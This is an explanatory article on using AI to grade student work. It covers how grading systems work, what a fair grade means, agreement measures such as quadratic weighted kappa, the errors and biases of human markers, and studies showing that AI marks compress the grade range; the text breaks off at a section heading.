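# Fairness of grades assigned by AI: bias, grade distributions and why instructors cannot rely on automated grading alone

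## How does an AI system assign a grade, and what would make the grade fair?

Automated grading uses software to mark students' work, such as essays, short answers or computer code. It predates chatbots. Quiz engines and programs that test students' code apply rules that an instructor wrote in advance, and large admissions and language tests such as the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language have long used automated essay scoring. More recently, it has become possible for any instructor to give an essay and a marking guide to a general-purpose large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) and get a mark back.

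A mark is the number that a piece of work receives, such as 62 out of 100. A grade band is the letter or class that number falls into. At a British university, 62 is an Upper Second, and the next class up, a First, begins at 70. The marking guide, or rubric, lists the criteria and describes work at each level. Researchers usually judge an AI mark by comparing it with a reference mark, which is the mark a human examiner gave the same work. The reference mark also has errors.

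Most instructors do not grade with AI yet. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) found that 77% of university faculty use AI somewhere in their teaching, but far fewer use it to grade. Elon University and AAC&U's *The AI Challenge* (2026), a survey of 1,057 American faculty in late 2025, found that 2% used generative AI a lot to grade and 9% used it a little. The survey is non-scientific by its own description, so these figures are rough. When the University of British Columbia (UBC) surveyed its faculty in early 2026, 7% of the 288 who used generative AI for teaching graded with it, or about 4% of everyone who answered the question. In American schools, Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) implies that about 9% of teachers have used AI for grading or written feedback, while Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that 16% used it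 to grade a year earlier. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap is not evidence of a decline. WBHM's *Research, curriculum and grading* reports a finding by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that educators who grade with the chatbot often automate much of the task, though nobody knows how many of those marks reached a student's record.

### Four kinds of grading system

In January 2026, Ofqual, the regulator of school and vocational qualifications in England, published Williamson's working paper *Principles of AI use in marking*, which compares the main ways of marking automatically. It begins with rule-based software, such as a program that gives the mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen". Four kinds of system go beyond fixed rules and differ mainly in what they learn from.

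A feature-based engine learns from essays that people have already marked. Its designers choose measurable properties of a text, perhaps 1,500 of them, such as its length or the complexity of its vocabulary. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that bring their combined total closest to the human marks. If the formula is simple enough, an expert can trace why an essay got 62. The choice of features matters because adding length, for example, may bring the output closer to the human marks even when the rubric gives no credit for length.

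When a neural network is trained on marked work, nobody chooses the features. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, possibly millions of them, until its output matches the human marks. The properties of the text that determine the mark may mean nothing to a human reader. Both this network and the feature-based engine are trained scoring engines, so they need a stock of marked answers. Those answers often have to be to the same question, but examination boards rarely reuse questions.

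To make a fine-tuned language model for grading, developers take a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text (Google's BERT is a common choice) and train it further on marked essays. A prompted language model doesn't get this further training. The instructor supplies the rubric and the student's work as text, and the model generates a mark. The rubric is part of the input and doesn't change the model itself, so one system can grade every question in every course, which is much of its appeal.

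Condensed, the comparison looks like this:

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on marked work | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Human marks, through chosen features | Human marks | General text, then human marks | General text |
| Experts can trace how the mark arose | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same work always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
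| Can pick up bias from human marks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can pick up bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The "No" in the last column applies only to a bare prompt. Deepshikha, in *EduMark AI*, describes a grading tool at Queen Mary University of London and advises instructors to include two or three examples of excellent, good and poor work in the prompt as reference standards. Any bias in how people graded those examples can then affect the AI's grades.

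AI grading can fall short on consistency, another row in the table, although most people expect computers to be consistent. Islam's *AI for Marking* starts from the strict requirement that two students who give the same answer should get the same mark. Rule-based software meets this requirement, but a language model may not. It generates text from probabilities, so two runs on the same essay can differ, and the provider may update the model between one class and the next.

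### One essay, from prompt to grade band

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) includes the wording of its prompts, so readers can trace how an essay was marked. For the study, three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities in March 2026.

To grade a Cambridge examination essay, which averaged 1,325 words, the researchers' software sends the model one block of text. It begins with an instruction to act as an experienced Cambridge examiner in the subject, followed by the task: "Mark the submission below on the institution's 0-100 scale." Next is the rubric, which in its condensed version has one line per band. A First requires "excellent range and command of material, original critical analysis" and an Upper Second requires "good knowledge, organised,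 clearly argued". The names of seven criteria follow, including use of sources and engagement with the question.

Corsi and colleagues varied what came after that. Some prompts included the share of earlier submissions in each band, which for Nottingham was about 9% Firsts, 50% Upper Seconds, 38% Lower Seconds and 3% Thirds. Some had instructions to choose a band before picking a mark within it, and others had instructions to assess each criterion separately and then combine the results. Some had no rubric.

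A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given all the text before it, and it produces a mark in the same way. In the study, the model returned a number, a statement of its confidence, and a probability for each mark that the university permits. British universities often allow only certain marks, and all three in the study permitted only 62, 65 and 68 between 60 and 69. A simple rule converts the number to a band. For example, an essay given 65 is an Upper Second because 65 lies between 60 and 69.

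This procedure differs from ordinary marking in two ways. The model received each essay in a separate request with no memory of the others, whereas a person marking forty essays can go back and compare them. The prompts also told the model to leave its assessment of the criteria out of the answer. This was reasonable for the study, because the researchers wanted the prompts to differ only in scoring method and not in how much text the model produced. But an instructor who copied the prompt would get a score, such as 65, without any reasons for it.

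The procedure can be even simpler. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) tested models on mock papers for the GCSE, the exam that pupils in most of the UK take at about sixteen. The mock papers come from Medly AI, which employs all three researchers. The instruction was essentially one line, telling the model to mark the answer using the mark scheme provided and reply with a whole number. That is probably enough for a two-mark question on the highest common factor of 84 and 126, where one mark is for a correct method and one is for the answer, 42. A creative-writing task got the same instruction. Its mark scheme gives 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy, but the model returned only a total out of 40, so a pupil could not tell how many marks were awarded for each.

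Deepshikha's template, by contrast, calls for a score and comments on what went well and what to improve. An educator reviews both the score and the comments before the student sees them.

### What "fair" can mean

Is the 65 fair? People who ask this may have any of four things in mind.

People who call a grade fair may mean that it is accurate for the student, meaning that an essay given a 65 deserved a 65 or something very close to it. In practice, an accurate mark is one that competent examiners would agree on, though they do not always agree.

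Fairness may also refer to how a system treats different groups of students. A system can be accurate on average and still make larger errors, or consistently grade too high or too low, for students who write in a second language. Williamson defines fairness as "comparable validity for identifiable and relevant groups", a definition taken from earlier work on automated scoring. Statisticians have developed several measures of this, which can produce different results for the same system.

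A mark can also be unfair because it depends on irrelevant features of the work. An assessment is meant to measure particular knowledge or skills, and the rubric specifies what earns credit. If longer sentences or rarer words raise the mark when the rubric does not reward them, the mark is unfair in this sense, even if it happens to be correct.

Finally, a fair grade depends on a fair process. The British government's principles for AI include explainability and a way to contest decisions, and a student who gets a 65 can reasonably ask for an explanation and a review. Having the model write out its reasons is of limited help because, as Williamson notes, the steps a language model reports may not be the ones that produced its answer. Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates, partly because the rules require human judgement.

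A system can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose twenty students in a class of forty write in their second language, and every essay in the class deserves a 65. If an AI system marked half of each group six points too high and the other half six points too low, a comparison of the two groups would show no difference, because the errors in both would be six points in size and average zero. Yet half the class would get a 71, which is a First, and half would get a 59, which is a Lower Second, for work of the same quality.

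Another engine might only count words. On a course where the stronger students happen to write more, its marks could be close to the reference marks for most of the class. It would also be easy to explain, and any student could check the count. But it ignores the rubric, so a student who makes a First-class argument in 900 words would get too low a mark, and once students learn the formula, next year's class will pad their work.

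Williamson cites an argument by Newton, who writes on the validity of assessment, that parents and students tolerate random error more readily than bias. Newton's explanation is that society adopted examinations to replace bribery and nepotism as ways of handing out opportunities, so bias defeats an examination's purpose in a way that random error does not. This is a plausible account of their attitudes, but the student with the 59 loses just as much from random error as from bias.

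### Measuring agreement with human marks

Most studies of AI grading focus on accuracy, which they measure as agreement with reference marks. Agreement cannot show whether a mark is based on the right evidence because, as Corsi and colleagues point out, two assessors can give the same mark while weighing entirely different evidence. Williamson therefore treats agreement as insufficient by itself. The measures are still worth learning because nearly every result in the field is reported as agreement.

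Exact agreement is the share of essays on which the two marks are identical. Band agreement is the share on which they fall in the same grade band. If the human examiner gave the Cambridge essay a 68 and the model a 65, the pair counts towards band agreement but not exact agreement. Many studies add a looser measure, adjacent agreement, which allows for small differences. Corsi and colleagues allow up to three marks, so this pair would count. Band agreement behaves oddly at the boundaries because, on a scale without gaps, marks of 60 and 69 agree but marks of 69 and 70 do not.

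Rank correlation compares the order in which two sets of marks place the students, and ignores the size of the marks. It is 1 when the two orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A system that took ten marks off every student would have a perfect rank correlation with the original marks, even though most students with Firsts would lose them.

The commonest measure in research on essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It asks how much disagreement there is compared with what chance alone would produce, and it counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones:

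$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_O}{D_E}, \quad \text{where} \quad D_O = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \left(\frac{i-j}{K-1}\right)^{2} O_{ij} \quad \text{and} \quad D_E = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \left(\frac{i-j}{K-1}\right)^{2} E_{ij}$$

Here $D_O$ is the observed disagreement and $D_E$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The squared fraction is the weight of a disagreement between grades *i* and *j*, and *K* is the number of possible grades. *O* is the number of essays that one marker graded *i* and the other graded *j*. *E* is the number expected if the two markers gave out grades in their usual proportions but without regard to the work. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

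Suppose a human examiner and an AI system each place twenty essays in three bands:

| Human band | AI: Lower Second | AI: Upper Second | AI: First | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Second | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Upper Second | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| First | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 | 20 |

They agree on 2 + 8 + 2 = 12 essays, so the band agreement is 60%. With three bands, a one-band disagreement has weight 1/4 and a two-band disagreement has weight 1. The other eight essays are all one band apart, so the observed disagreement is 8 × 1/4 = 2.

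The expected count for each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 20. For essays that the human put in the Lower Second and the AI in the Upper Second, this gives 5 × 14 / 20 = 3.5. The expected counts for the four cells where the grades are one band apart add up to 3.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 3.5 = 10 essays, and those for the two corner cells to 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. Expected disagreement is therefore 10 × 1/4 + 1.5 × 1 = 4, and QWK = 1 − 2/4 = 0.50.

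On the customary scale that Fox and colleagues use, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels can obscure large differences in individual grades. In this example, where agreement is moderate, three of the five students who got a First from the human examiner lost it.

Part of the shortfall arises because the AI system put fourteen essays in the middle band and the examiner put only ten there. Even if both had ranked the class identically, four essays would still have ended up one band apart, and QWK could not have risen above 0.75. Corsi and colleagues therefore also report a normalised QWK, which divides QWK by this ceiling and here gives 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67. The normalised figure isolates how well the system ranks the work, but students receive the uncorrected marks.

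A system that gave every essay an Upper Second would agree with the examiner on ten of the twenty essays, only two fewer than the AI system. Its QWK would be exactly 0, because its observed disagreement would equal the disagreement expected by chance. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) gives the same reason for preferring QWK to plain accuracy: giving every essay the most frequent score can produce an accuracy of 60% or more and a kappa of zero.

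Agreement within one point makes a system that gives every student the same mark look even better. In the three-band example, such a system is never more than one band out, so it scores 100%. It also scores 100% on the two-mark mathematics question if it gives every pupil one mark. On a five-point scale where 5% of the class earns a 1, 20% a 2, 50% a 3, 20% a 4 and 5% a 5, giving everybody a 3 is within one point for 90% of students. A vendor's claim of 90% agreement within one point may therefore describe a system that doesn't distinguish between students' work at all. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) uses the measure because human assessors were often inconsistent by a point themselves, and it seems harsh to count such a difference as an error. It is sensible to report the measure alongside what a constant mark would have scored on the same class.

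QWK can also be misleading when most of a class receives the same grade. Suppose the examiner and the AI system each give nineteen of twenty essays an Upper Second and one a Lower Second, but they choose different essays for the Lower Second. They agree on 90% of the essays, yet QWK is about −0.05. Albatarni and Elsayed show in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that the measure can become unstable or misleading depending on dataset size, grade imbalance and the range of the scale.

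*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adds that the squared penalty need not match the size of a difference under the rubric. This can happen with the universities' mark scales. Corsi and colleagues count steps between the marks that occur in the data, so moving from 62 to 65 is one step. At Cambridge and Nottingham, the permitted marks are further apart towards the ends of the scale, so one step there can cover a wider gap in marks but carry the same small penalty.

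## How reliable and fair are the human marks used for comparison?

An agreement figure is only as reliable as the human marks it is based on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found that most treat human ratings as the benchmark, even though human raters disagree with each other. If the examiner gives an essay 68 and the model gives it 62, the six-mark difference counts as the model's error in such a study, even though the examiner may be wrong.

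### How closely human markers agree

Much of the research on essay scoring uses a few public collections that two people have marked independently. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculated how well the two markers agreed in two of these collections. In ASAP, a set of essays by American school students on eight topics, QWK between the markers averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 depending on the topic. In ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, it averaged only 0.50 across six criteria such as grammar and vocabulary, although all the markers were trained. *ICLE++* (2026), a newer collection, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.755 for overall quality, a similar measure on which 1 is perfect agreement.

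England's school exam boards have much more data. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marking events from summer 2017. While examiners mark on screen, the boards include some responses that senior examiners have already marked, without saying which ones. The difference between the ordinary examiner's mark and the senior examiners' "definitive" mark shows how consistent the marking is. Rhead and colleagues used these differences to estimate how likely a candidate was to receive the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. The probability was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification but 0.52 for one in English language and literature, so nearly half the candidates in that English qualification would have got a different grade from the senior examiners, though almost always only one grade higher or lower.

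The 0.52 slightly understates how well the examiners mark, because an essay can have more than one defensible mark and the boards' systems record only one. But the boards have two advantages over an instructor who marks a single essay alone. First, they monitor their examiners, who have ten years of examining experience on average, according to Ofqual. Second, a qualification adds up marks from many questions and several papers, so some errors cancel out, and the grade for the whole qualification is more dependable than the grade for any one paper.

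Examiners agree more easily on short answers. Rhead and colleagues attribute the high figures in mathematics to questions that carry few marks and have an objectively correct answer. An earlier paper, *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, notes that examiners' marks generally correlate more highly on exams made up of structured questions than on exams with essays. NFER's *A Review of Literature on Marking Reliability Research* adds that clearly specified mark schemes and lower maximum marks may make marking more reliable. So when an AI system and an examiner disagree about a one-mark factual question, one of them has probably made a mistake, but when they disagree by five marks about an essay, it is much harder to know who is closer to the right mark.

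### The deserved mark plus error

Statisticians describe this with a simple model, in which the mark a student receives, $X$, is the mark the work deserves, $T$, plus an error, $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

The error is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averages zero, and has nothing to do with how good the work is. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences in the work:

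$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the marks a class deserves have a standard deviation of 8 and the examiner's errors have one of 4. The variances are 64 and 16, so reliability is 64 / (64 + 16) = 0.80. Nobody can observe the deserved marks, but if two examiners mark the class independently and are equally error-prone, the correlation between their marks estimates the reliability.

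Even with a reliability of 0.80, many students end up in the wrong grade band. If marking errors follow a bell curve, an essay that deserves 65, in the middle of the Upper Second band, has about a 21% chance of landing in a different band. For an essay that deserves 62, the chance is about 33%, mostly because its mark can easily fall below 60.

Reliability also depends on how much the deserved marks vary within the class. If the same examiner marked a class whose deserved marks had a standard deviation of only 4, reliability would drop to 16 / 32 = 0.50 with no change in the quality of the marking. A low figure may therefore mean that the students deserved similar marks.

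Averaging two independent marks halves the error variance. In the first class, this would raise reliability from 0.80 to 64 / 72, or about 0.89. The *Review of double marking research* (2014) describes an experiment by Wood and Quinn in which ten examiners marked 100 English scripts. Moving from one marker to two brought a "very considerable reduction in inconsistency". A third or fourth marker improves reliability less than the second does.

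Errors in the human marks also limit how well an AI system can appear to perform. In the class with reliability of 0.80, a system that always gave the deserved mark would correlate with the examiner's marks at √0.80, or about 0.89. Uto uses this reasoning to estimate the QWK that a perfect scorer could be expected to reach when the reference is the average or sum of two human marks. These estimates average 0.93 for ASAP and 0.82 for ELLIPSE.

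Uto also shows that researchers often set the standard for human-level scoring too low. They require a system to agree with the reference marks only as well as two humans agree with each other. But the average of two marks contains less error than either mark alone, so it is easier to agree with. On ASAP, two humans agree with each other at 0.754, but an additional human marker, no better than those two, would agree with their average at about 0.805. A scorer built on the language model BERT averaged 0.752, which nearly equals the agreement between two humans but is below the level expected of a single human on the same test.

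All of this assumes that the markers' errors are independent. Uto defines the deserved mark as the average that a whole population of markers would give. That average can be estimated, but it includes any bias the markers share. If every marker took three marks off essays with unidiomatic English, when the rubric said nothing about idiom, the lower mark would count as the deserved one. Two markers with the same prejudice would agree closely, and their marks would look reliable. Studies of agreement can't find this kind of bias, so researchers have looked for it with experiments.

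### Names, labels and earlier work

Experiments on grading bias usually give graders the same work but different information about the student, so any systematic difference in the marks must come from that information. Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, combined 20 such experiments with 1,935 graders in total. The information concerned the student's ethnic background, educational difficulties, physical attractiveness or poor performance on earlier work. Overall, it shifted marks by 0.36 standard deviations. When everyone grades the same essay, the standard deviation measures how much the graders' marks differ, so if it were 5 marks, the bias would be 1.8 marks.

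Malouff and Thorsteinsson found no significant difference in bias between school and university work, or between kinds of information about the student. Knowing that a student did badly before therefore seems to matter about as much as knowing the student's ethnicity, although 20 studies are too few to rule out moderate differences. The graders in these experiments had also just been given a piece of information about a stranger. An instructor who has taught a student for a term knows far more, which could strengthen or weaken the bias.

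Experimenters have to prevent graders from guessing the purpose of the study. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* describes an experiment in which 1,549 schoolteachers believed they were taking part in research on how educators evaluate writing. The researcher had them grade a personal narrative because a story about the writer's own life can hint at race without stating it. For the same reason, a text can reveal who the student is even when the name is hidden for anonymous marking.

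### The order of marking

*30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023), the largest study of human grading, examines how the order in which instructors mark work affects their grading. It uses records from 2014 to 2022 from Canvas, the University of Michigan's learning platform. The analysis put all the scores for an assignment on a common scale and controlled for differences between graders and for students' backgrounds and previous grades. Work that a grader marked between 50th and 60th scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces. Comments on later work were more negative and less polite. Students whose work was marked later were also more likely to ask for a regrade, even compared with students who had the same score, which suggests that the grading got worse and not just stricter.

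Canvas lists submissions alphabetically by default, so students with surnames late in the alphabet tend to be marked late. According to UMSI's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), the university's own account of the research, alphabetical marking raised the scores of students with surnames from A to E by 0.3 points out of 100 and lowered scores at the end of the alphabet by the same amount. About 5% of graders worked from Z to A, and the pattern reversed for them.

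The paper gives this surname effect as about 0.15 standard deviations in its text but about 0.02 in its chart. The chart is more likely to be right. If a 0.3-point effect were 0.15 standard deviations, the standard deviation of the scores would be only 2 points out of 100, whereas 0.02 implies a more believable 15 points.

*Hungry Professors?* (Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues, 2024) found no such effect in more than 14,000 oral exams at the University of Lausanne's law school, where the administration assigns time slots more or less at random. Grades fell as the day went on, but the decline disappeared once the researchers accounted for the programme, because the late slots contained more exams from the bachelor's programmes, whose students get lower grades. Grades also rose slightly before a break and fell after it, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners got tired and then recovered.

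The same explanation cannot account for the Michigan result, because Pei and colleagues compared scores within each assignment. However, graders could choose the order themselves and may have left weak or confusing work until last. The reversal among the Z-to-A graders is the best evidence that order itself matters, and it suggests an effect of a fraction of a point. Surname only roughly indicates when a student's work was marked, so the full effect of being marked late could be larger. Both findings may be correct, since marking sixty written assignments is a different task from examining students face to face.

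### What anonymous marking removes

Anonymous marking hides the student's name, which keeps the marker from recalling what they know about the student, such as last term's grade. It withholds most of the information about students that markers were given in the experiments Malouff and Thorsteinsson combined. It works less well in a small seminar, where the instructor may have discussed the essay with its author, or when the writing itself reveals who the student is.

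Hiding students' names also doesn't prevent the rest of a script from influencing the mark for each answer. Ofqual's *Review of Literature on Item-level Marking Research* (2014) explains that when one examiner marks a whole paper, the mark for one answer may depend on the student's answers to unrelated questions. A brilliant first answer, for example, can earn the second some undeserved credit. Marking everyone's first answer before moving on to the second makes this less likely. Some students' work will still be marked late in the pile, but shuffling the pile stops the same students from being last every time.

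Anonymity does not remove random error either. An experiment in academic peer review, a related kind of judgement, measured both bias and random error. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* explains that at least three reviewers assessed each paper with the authors' names visible and at least three assessed it without them. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports that reviewers who could see the names favoured papers with more senior coauthors and rated Asian first authors lower than white ones. But reliability was only moderate under both systems, and the two systems' lists of top-rated papers overlapped by just 40%.

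### The argument from human inconsistency

These findings lead to the best argument for AI grading. Human marks vary with the marker, with what the marker knows about the student, and possibly with the time of day. Software doesn't get tired, and an instructor can delete the student's name before giving it the essay. On this view, an AI system could be fairer than a person even if it agreed with human markers only moderately, because much of the disagreement would come from errors in the human marks.

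In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) argue that fatigue and shifting standards make human grading inconsistent. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, on a bioinformatics course in Ljubljana in 2024/25. Yet they judged the models against the marks of human teaching assistants, which they call the gold standard. Five of the six models agreed with the assistants on 85% to 90% of the rubric's criteria. If the assistants are as inconsistent as the paper argues, some of the remaining disagreements are the assistants' mistakes, but there is no way to tell from the study how many.

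A model that receives each essay separately treats the sixtieth the same as the first, so fatigue does not affect its marks. The marks can still vary from run to run, and even perfect consistency would not make them fair, because the model could apply a bad rule to every essay.

A consistent bias can do more harm over a degree than larger random errors. Suppose ten different people each mark one of a student's essays, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 4 marks. Some errors help the student and others hurt, so the error in the average has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 marks. If the university instead uses one AI system for every course, and the system takes off 3 marks each time because of the student's writing style, the average after ten essays is still 3 marks too low. Running the system again as a second marker wouldn't reveal the problem. A prejudice that most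 human markers share would also remain in the average, so whether human or AI marking is fairer depends on how large the shared bias is in each case.

When a scoring engine is trained on enough human marks, the markers' random errors largely average out, and the engine can become more reliable than any one of them. Biases that the markers share remain. If they consistently gave lower marks to a certain style of writing, the engine will learn to do so too, and deleting the names won't help because the style is in the text. Marked examples in a prompt carry the same risk, and Poličar and colleagues' prompts included up to ten answers that their assistants had graded.

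Williamson points out that developers may want a system either to replicate human marking, including its flaws, or to improve on it, and that these aims need different evidence. Agreement with human marks is reasonable evidence of replication but poor evidence of improvement, because a system that corrected a bias in those marks would agree with them less and therefore appear worse.

Researchers can test for bias without knowing the correct mark by putting different student names on identical work, which should get the same mark each time. AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) describes a planned experiment of this kind with 3,000 teachers. One third of the teachers will mark without AI, and the rest will have access to a chatbot. The experiment is designed to measure how much the student's name changes the mark and whether the chatbot makes that difference smaller or larger.

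## Do AI systems spread grades differently from human markers?

When AI systems mark essays, their marks usually vary less than human marks for the same work. Researchers call this compression. Suppose the human marks for a class run from 45 to 80 and the AI marks run from 55 to 70. The two averages may be the same, but most students who got a First from the human marker would lose it, and the weakest students would move up a band.

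Two British studies from 2026 measured the compression of AI grades for university essays. Both compared AI marks with human marks, and errors in the human marks can produce a similar pattern even when an AI system marks perfectly. Working out how much of the effect is real therefore takes some arithmetic.

### Psychology essays from three universities

The larger study is OpRaise, a Cambridge-led project that includes Corsi and colleagues. OpRaise published its first results in *AI in University Assessment* in May 2026, and Corsi and colleagues' full analysis of the 761 psychology assignments followed in October. The assignments came from 125 volunteers, whose universities had already marked the work for their degrees. Cambridge supplied 133 exam essays, while Nottingham supplied 172 assignments and Manchester Metropolitan 456, including research reports and case studies as well as essays.

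The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model. They also combined the marks from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash into a weighted average, in which the models with smaller errors counted for more. OpRaise reports how well this combined mark agreed with the human mark:

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grade band | 63% | 53% | 35% |
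| Average difference in marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| QWK | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The band figures look worse next to a baseline of giving every essay a 65 without reading it. Among the assignments kept for testing, 53% of the Cambridge essays had a human mark in the 60s, so the baseline would have matched the human band that often, against 63% for the AI. At Nottingham about half the marks were in the 60s, so the AI's 53% is hardly better than the baseline. At Manchester Met 36% were in the 60s, and the baseline would have beaten the AI by one percentage point. The AI marks there do contain some information about quality, since the QWK and the rank correlation are above zero, but the band figure doesn't show it.

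Every model compressed the marks at every university. The standard deviation of the AI marks ranged from 0.47 of the human figure (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.82 (Claude at Nottingham). Cambridge's human marks had a standard deviation of 8.6, so Gemini's had one of about 4. AI and human marks agreed on average somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s, depending on the university. Below that point the AI marks were too high, and above it they were too low. Corsi and colleagues give the average error for assignments at each level:

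| Human mark | AI mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

If the AI's error were average for the band, an essay that human markers gave 75 would get about 63 from the AI and drop from a First to an Upper Second. When human markers put two assignments ten marks apart, the AI's marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3.

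Changing the prompts did little to fix this. Telling the model what share of earlier students had received marks in each band cut the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini but didn't help GPT. Some prompts also included a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle and an instruction to use the full scale. These additions didn't improve any model's accuracy and made Claude slightly less accurate. Compared with using no rubric, providing the university's full rubric left Claude and GPT about as accurate and added 1.3 marks to Gemini's average error. The researchers tried only one wording of each instruction and never gave the models marked examples, so other prompts might work better.

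Marking the work again doesn't help much, because the errors are stable. Each model marked 165 of the assignments five times. Gemini put 99% of them in the same band every time, Claude 98% and GPT 87%.

Using several models didn't solve the problem either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if their errors were independent. The models may share biases, such as the preference for complex sentences that all three showed. But some of this shared error probably comes from the human markers, because a mistaken human mark makes all three models look wrong in the same direction.

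The October analysis shows that the wider range of grades at Manchester Met explains little of why the AI did so much worse there. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, a summary from May, suggests that this range was to blame, since AI marks are least accurate at the extremes. But the average error at Manchester Met was 3.1 marks larger than at Cambridge, and the different mix of grades accounts for only 0.4 of that. Even among assignments in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or the human marking could explain the rest of the gap, but the study cannot separate their effects. An instructor at a fourth university cannot know which of the three sets of results to expect.

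### Bioscience essays under four conditions

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, used fewer essays but looked at each of the rubric's criteria separately. They chose 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from a pool of 450, aiming to cover the whole range of marks. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, and a weighted combination of these gave the overall mark. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 Instant, then marked the same criteria under four conditions. The human average was 66.1, and the AI averages differed from it as follows:

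| What ChatGPT received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| A: the rubric and the essay | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| B: the same, with all essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| C: human marks as well | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| D: human marks and feedback as well | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

The +1.2 difference is small enough to be due to chance. The largest rise came when ChatGPT marked the essays one after another in the same chat, and nobody has explained why. The Times Higher Education headline *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) is correct about the averages, but ChatGPT tended to give the strongest essays lower marks than the academics did.

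ChatGPT's marks were less spread out than the human marks in all eight combinations of version and condition. The standard deviation of its overall marks was 1.5 to 4.5 marks lower, and its spread on the separate criteria was 28% to 76% of the human spread. The difference was greatest in condition B. Giving ChatGPT human marks and feedback did not remove it.

For individual essays, the overall AI mark ranged from 24 marks below the human mark to 21 above it. The 40-mark difference quoted in press coverage comes from one criterion, organisation, where the differences ranged from −37 to +40. Such errors partly cancel when seven criteria go into one mark, so a student who received the criterion marks as feedback could get seriously wrong advice about what to improve even if the overall mark was about right.

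Kay and colleagues also estimated that ChatGPT's marks barely rise as human marks rise. Their model predicts a ChatGPT mark of about 66 for an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 for one with a human mark of 80. That is a rise of about 0.03 for each additional human mark. However, they report the slope as 0.038, with a standard error of 0.008 and a *t* value of 3.6. These numbers are inconsistent, because *t* should be the estimate divided by its standard error, and 0.038 / 0.008 is 4.75. A slope of about 0.03 would fit the reported standard error and *t* value. The discrepancy has little practical importance, since both slopes are almost flat.

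A slope this flat raises doubts about the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT broadly distinguishes better essays from weaker ones but marks them too close together. In a simple regression, the slope equals the correlation between the two sets of marks multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. ChatGPT's marks had 28% to 76% of the spread of the academics' marks, so a slope of 0.038 implies a correlation between 0.05 and 0.14. This is a rough estimate because the paper's regression also adjusts for the criterion and the version of ChatGPT. Still, it suggests that ChatGPT's ranking of the essays barely matched the academics', which is a worse problem than marking them too close together.

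The average grade seems to depend heavily on the AI system. OpRaise's models marked 2.5 marks too low when combined, while ChatGPT usually marked too high. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared a panel of AI systems on 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a 1,000-point scale. The average grades of the harshest and most generous systems were 219 points apart. On the ASAP essays, the gap between the AI systems was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between the two trained human raters. A panel will have a wider range than a pair, but that can hardly account for a difference this large.

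### How much compression is real?

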